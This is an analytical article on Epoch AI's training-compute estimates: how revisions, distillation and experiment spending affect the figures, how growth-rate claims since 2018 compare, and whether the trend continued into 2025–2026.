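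The growth chart's table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than the earlier estimate. The estimate for AlphaGo Master has fallen by a similar factor, to 3.4 × 10^20. Both now rank below AlphaGo Lee, the version from early 2016, at 1.9 × 10^21. Epoch must have made the change after its May 2024 study, which excluded the two programs because their compute was unusually high.

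The changelog doesn't mention the revision. One possible reason for it is that the new figures leave out game simulation. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, and according to Epoch's 2024 study, most of the compute went into simulating those games. For this to explain the whole drop, simulation would have to account for about 99.7% of the original total. That is conceivable, because the program evaluated many possible continuations before each move.

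A change this large is far outside even the Speculative range, so it looks like a change in what Epoch counts rather than a better measurement of the same thing. The confidence labels don't cover that kind of change.

It is also unclear whether Epoch treats all game-playing systems alike. The same table lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing model above 10^23 FLOP after AlphaGo Zero, so Epoch has apparently raised or added AlphaStar's figure since then. The AlphaGo programs used so much more compute than other models of their time that including them noticeably changes the fitted growth of frontier compute.

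### What the figure leaves out

AlphaGo Zero's simulated games raise the question of whether compute used to produce training data counts as training compute. The same question arises for language models when a developer has a large model write text and then trains a smaller model on it, a technique known as distillation. Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. DataHub's copy of the frontier subset has a separate column for compute used to generate such data, so a user could add that compute to the total where Epoch has an estimate.

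Training data may also come from another company's model. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. An estimate based on MiniMax's own training run would not include any of the compute used for Claude.

Experiments are a larger omission. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with companies' total R&D compute spending. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their totals when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

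| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on items such as trial runs, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu converted Epoch's FLOP estimates into dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose compute is very uncertain. Without them, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%.

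These are shares of spending, so they may understate the final runs' share of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with failed jobs and idle time between runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. This is also lower than OpenAI's share would suggest, but their estimate covers a single model rather than a company's whole research programme.

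The filings limit how far Epoch could have underestimated training compute, though they don't give the compute of any individual model. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's spending, so their true cost can't have been more than about 4.4 times the estimate.

Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are counted along with the final training run, because projections put OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. The database's training compute figure can therefore fall from one model to the next even when a company uses more compute overall to develop its models.

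## The growth rates drawn from the data

Each growth rate drawn from the database is the slope of a straight line. An analyst plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its publication date and fits the line that leaves the smallest squared errors. If the base-10 logarithm rises by *b* per year, compute multiplies by 10^*b* per year. The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

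doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (growth per year)

Compute that grows 4.4 times a year doubles every 5.6 months. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4 times a year and about 3,100-fold at 5 times a year.

### The claims since 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published the first widely quoted rate in 2018. From 15 systems, they found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI's growth chart now gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, the largest of the 15. With that figure, compute would have grown only 4.2 times a year from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. But the evidence for fast early growth doesn't rest only on AlphaGo Zero. In the same table, Google's translation system GNMT used 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet only four years later,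 a growth rate of about 11 times a year.

In 2021, Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth in training compute had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues summarise his evidence as GPT-3 having used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On today's figures, the ratio is about 480. Growth did slow, though, with the compute of the largest known training run increasing by a factor of about 2.9 a year from GNMT in 2016 to GPT-3 in 2020.

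Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results in 2022 by dividing the history into three eras. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo, doubled every 9.9 months from a much higher starting point. In their view, OpenAI and Lyzhov had fitted a single trend to small samples that mixed ordinary and very large models. But their large-scale trend used just 16 models. They chose these by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and said they were not confident in the distinction between ordinary and very large models.

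Epoch AI re-examined compute growth in May 2024, using 333 compute estimates for 2010 onwards, up from 98, and recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. A later refit for the growth chart used 428 models. The newest claim appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, and covers only language models that ranked in the top five by compute.

| Claim | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
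|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 | 2012–2018 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 22 | 2018–2020 | under 1.4 | over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 98 | 2010–2022 | 4.4 (3.8–5.3) | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 | 2015–2022 | 2.3 (1.6–3.0) | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024, notable | 333 | 2010–2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024, frontier | top 10 at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
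| Epoch AI, 2024, recent frontier | top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, growth chart | 428 | 2010–2025 | 4.7 (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, dashboard | top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 months |

The intervals are 95% for 2022 and 90% after that. The growth chart's headline gives a rate of 4.4 times a year, although the results table below it gives 4.7. Both values lie within the stated interval, but over five years the higher one implies about 40% more growth.

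The dashboard also lists total growth since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5 times a year would take 5.7 years to reach that total, so the trend probably includes few models released after late 2025.

### How definitions and outliers change the slope

The choice of models can affect the growth rate more than statistical error does. When Epoch AI applied its old definition of frontier models to the 2024 data, it got a growth rate of 3.7 times a year, with an interval of 3.4 to 4.0. The new definition, which covers models in the top 10 at release, gave 5.3 times a year. The two intervals don't overlap, even though the underlying database was the same. The exact cut-off hardly matters, since every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave a rate between 5.15 and 5.44.

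The rate for recent years is less stable. In 2023, Lohn analysed Epoch's data and found that frontier growth had slowed after about 2017. Lohn defined the frontier by closeness to the previous compute record, a method Epoch AI considers more sensitive to outliers than its own ranking. Epoch nevertheless found a similar slowdown when it allowed the fitted line to bend. The bent line scored better than the straight one in every resampled dataset on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters.

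How fast compute grew after the bend depends on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which at the time had very high estimates for 2017. They pull up the line just before the bend and so flatten it afterwards. The shape of the line matters too, because an analyst can require the two segments to meet or allow a sudden jump between them:

| Recent frontier growth per year | Segments meet | Jump allowed |
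|---|---|---|
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Without them | 4.2 | 4.8 |

A single straight line fitted to the whole period from 2010 gives 5.3 whether or not the two systems are excluded. Epoch has since cut its estimates for both so much that they are no longer outliers, so excluding them should matter less in any new fit.

The training compute of notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Epoch attributes this mostly to catching up, because language models started small and reached the overall frontier around 2020. Among the ten largest language models, compute grew by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The estimate for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone is 10.9, but its interval is much wider, from 4.0 to 62.6.

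Epoch has kept the main claim of the 2022 paper, that compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It has dropped the old frontier definition and no longer treats large-scale models as a separate trend growing 2.3 times a year. It says the date of the slowdown and the growth rates around it are not robust, and it can't rule out that growth across all notable models has accelerated. Data from February 2022 to May 2024 alone gave a growth rate of 4.4 times a year, but with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8, so they did little to confirm the trend.

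### What the error bars cover

Epoch AI calculated the 2024 intervals by bootstrapping. It drew 1,000 new samples from its list of models, with some models appearing several times and others not at all, and refitted the line to each sample. Its description of the procedure doesn't include redrawing each model's compute from the range of uncertainty for that model. The growth chart uses the standard error of the slope instead, and Epoch states there that it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

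With either method, the interval reflects some of the estimation error. Random, independent errors add to the scatter around the line, which widens the interval. Errors that push many estimates in the same direction don't widen it in this way.

A single compute estimate can greatly change the calculated growth rate. Training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020) and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (March 2023), a 67-fold increase in 2.8 years, or 4.5 times a year. If the GPT-4 figure is off by up to a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.6 times a year, and the full range allowed by GPT-4's Speculative label widens that to about 1.3 to 15.

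A fit to hundreds of models is much steadier. If 428 models were spread evenly over 15 years, tripling the compute of the newest one would raise the growth rate by only about 0.1%. Random errors in the other estimates would also tend to cancel out.

Errors shared by all closed models would not cancel out, and they would distort the growth rate because these models are concentrated in recent years and near the top of the chart. Epoch's estimates for them often rely on the same assumptions about chip prices and utilisation, or on the same relationship between compute and benchmark scores. Suppose the leading language models were spread evenly over six years and all the estimates from the last three years were three times too high. Correcting them would lower the growth rate from 5 to about 3.8 times a year, which is below Epoch's 90% interval. Correcting a shared error of 50% would lower it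 to about 4.5. Adding more closed models with the same bias would not remove the error. If every estimate since 2020 were too high by the same factor, however, correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope.

### How the trend has performed as a forecast

To check its 2024 result, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected training compute growing 4 and 5 times a year. This gave 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model when GPT-4 came out, and 4–8 × 10^25 when Gemini Ultra came out in December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' training compute, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall within those ranges.

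This was a weak test because both models were already in the data that produced the rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates would have put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 is within that range, but the range is wide. The 2022 paper's large-scale trend of 2.3 times a year would have done worse, projecting about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

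The models released in 2025 are a better test of the trend because Epoch published its range before they appeared. The same projection from GPT-3 gives 2.1–6.0 × 10^26 FLOP for February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and 3.6–11 × 10^26 FLOP for July, when it released Grok 4. Epoch's estimates for the two models are 3.5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, both within the projected ranges. The trend held up well for another year, as far as one can trust the estimates for two closed models from the same company.

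Epoch's forecast of how many models would pass 10^26 FLOP looks less successful. In May 2025, Epoch AI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.6 times a year and projected about 10 notable models above that level by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario for 2027 and 80 in its aggressive one. The growth chart's table, which ends in September 2025, lists only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4, which Epoch estimated separately, would be a fourth. Unless developers have released many such models without enough detail for an estimate, the total is probably closer to the conservative scenario.

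### The largest training run in 2026

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since Grok 4, it would have reached roughly 3.5–4.8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed larger runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6 is the strongest candidate for an undisclosed training compute record. According to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a short item on a Chinese games site, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had trained it on more than 100,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about 58 days. A new record is therefore plausible but not established, because the length of the run isn't public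 and reinforcement learning may have used the chips less efficiently.

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By the same calculation, the cluster would have needed only 24 days to pass GPT-4.5's estimated 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast was probably right.

Hardware would allow an even larger run. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch's dashboard. Training on all of it for three months at 40% utilisation would use about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to keep up with the trend. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so the largest run can't grow at twice that rate indefinitely, because it would have to last ever longer or use an ever larger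 share of the world's chips.

The best evidence for slower growth comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion thread (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If Epoch also tends to overestimate compute for closed models, its estimates share an error that a larger sample can't remove.

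In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP. His working guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26, which would still be below Grok 4. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of model capabilities in November 2026.

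Epoch noted in 2025 that the models trained with the most compute are not necessarily the most capable. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. If Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is right, training compute for leading models grew only about 2.3 times a year from GPT-4 to mid-2026. The largest training run may have grown faster, and GPT-6 probably set a new record. But there isn't enough public data after Grok 4 to tell whether the record is still growing 4 to 5 times a year.

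### Studies that rely on the growth rates

Errors in a growth rate carry over into any forecast built on it. In 2022, Lohn and Musser used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time to project the cost of future training runs. They concluded that growth was unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Compute grows a thousandfold in 2.8 years at OpenAI's rate, compared with 4.7 years if it grows 4.4 times a year. This difference changes the date at which costs become prohibitive, but doesn't affect their argument that growth must eventually slow.

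Epoch also breaks down the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three trends. It estimates that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, the number of chips by 1.7 and training time by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, compared with 4.2 for training compute measured directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing values, since the three trends come from different sets of models. When it used only models with all three values, the combined rate was 4.3. This result only partly confirms the breakdown, because Epoch calculates many compute figures by multiplying the same three quantities by an assumed utilisation.

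The breakdown matters for forecasts because training runs can't keep getting longer forever. In a study of the longest training runs, Epoch AI warns that overall compute growth could slow after 2027 if training time stops increasing, unless developers compensate with more chips. Without those extra chips, growth would fall to between 2.4 and 2.7 times a year, based on the figures above.
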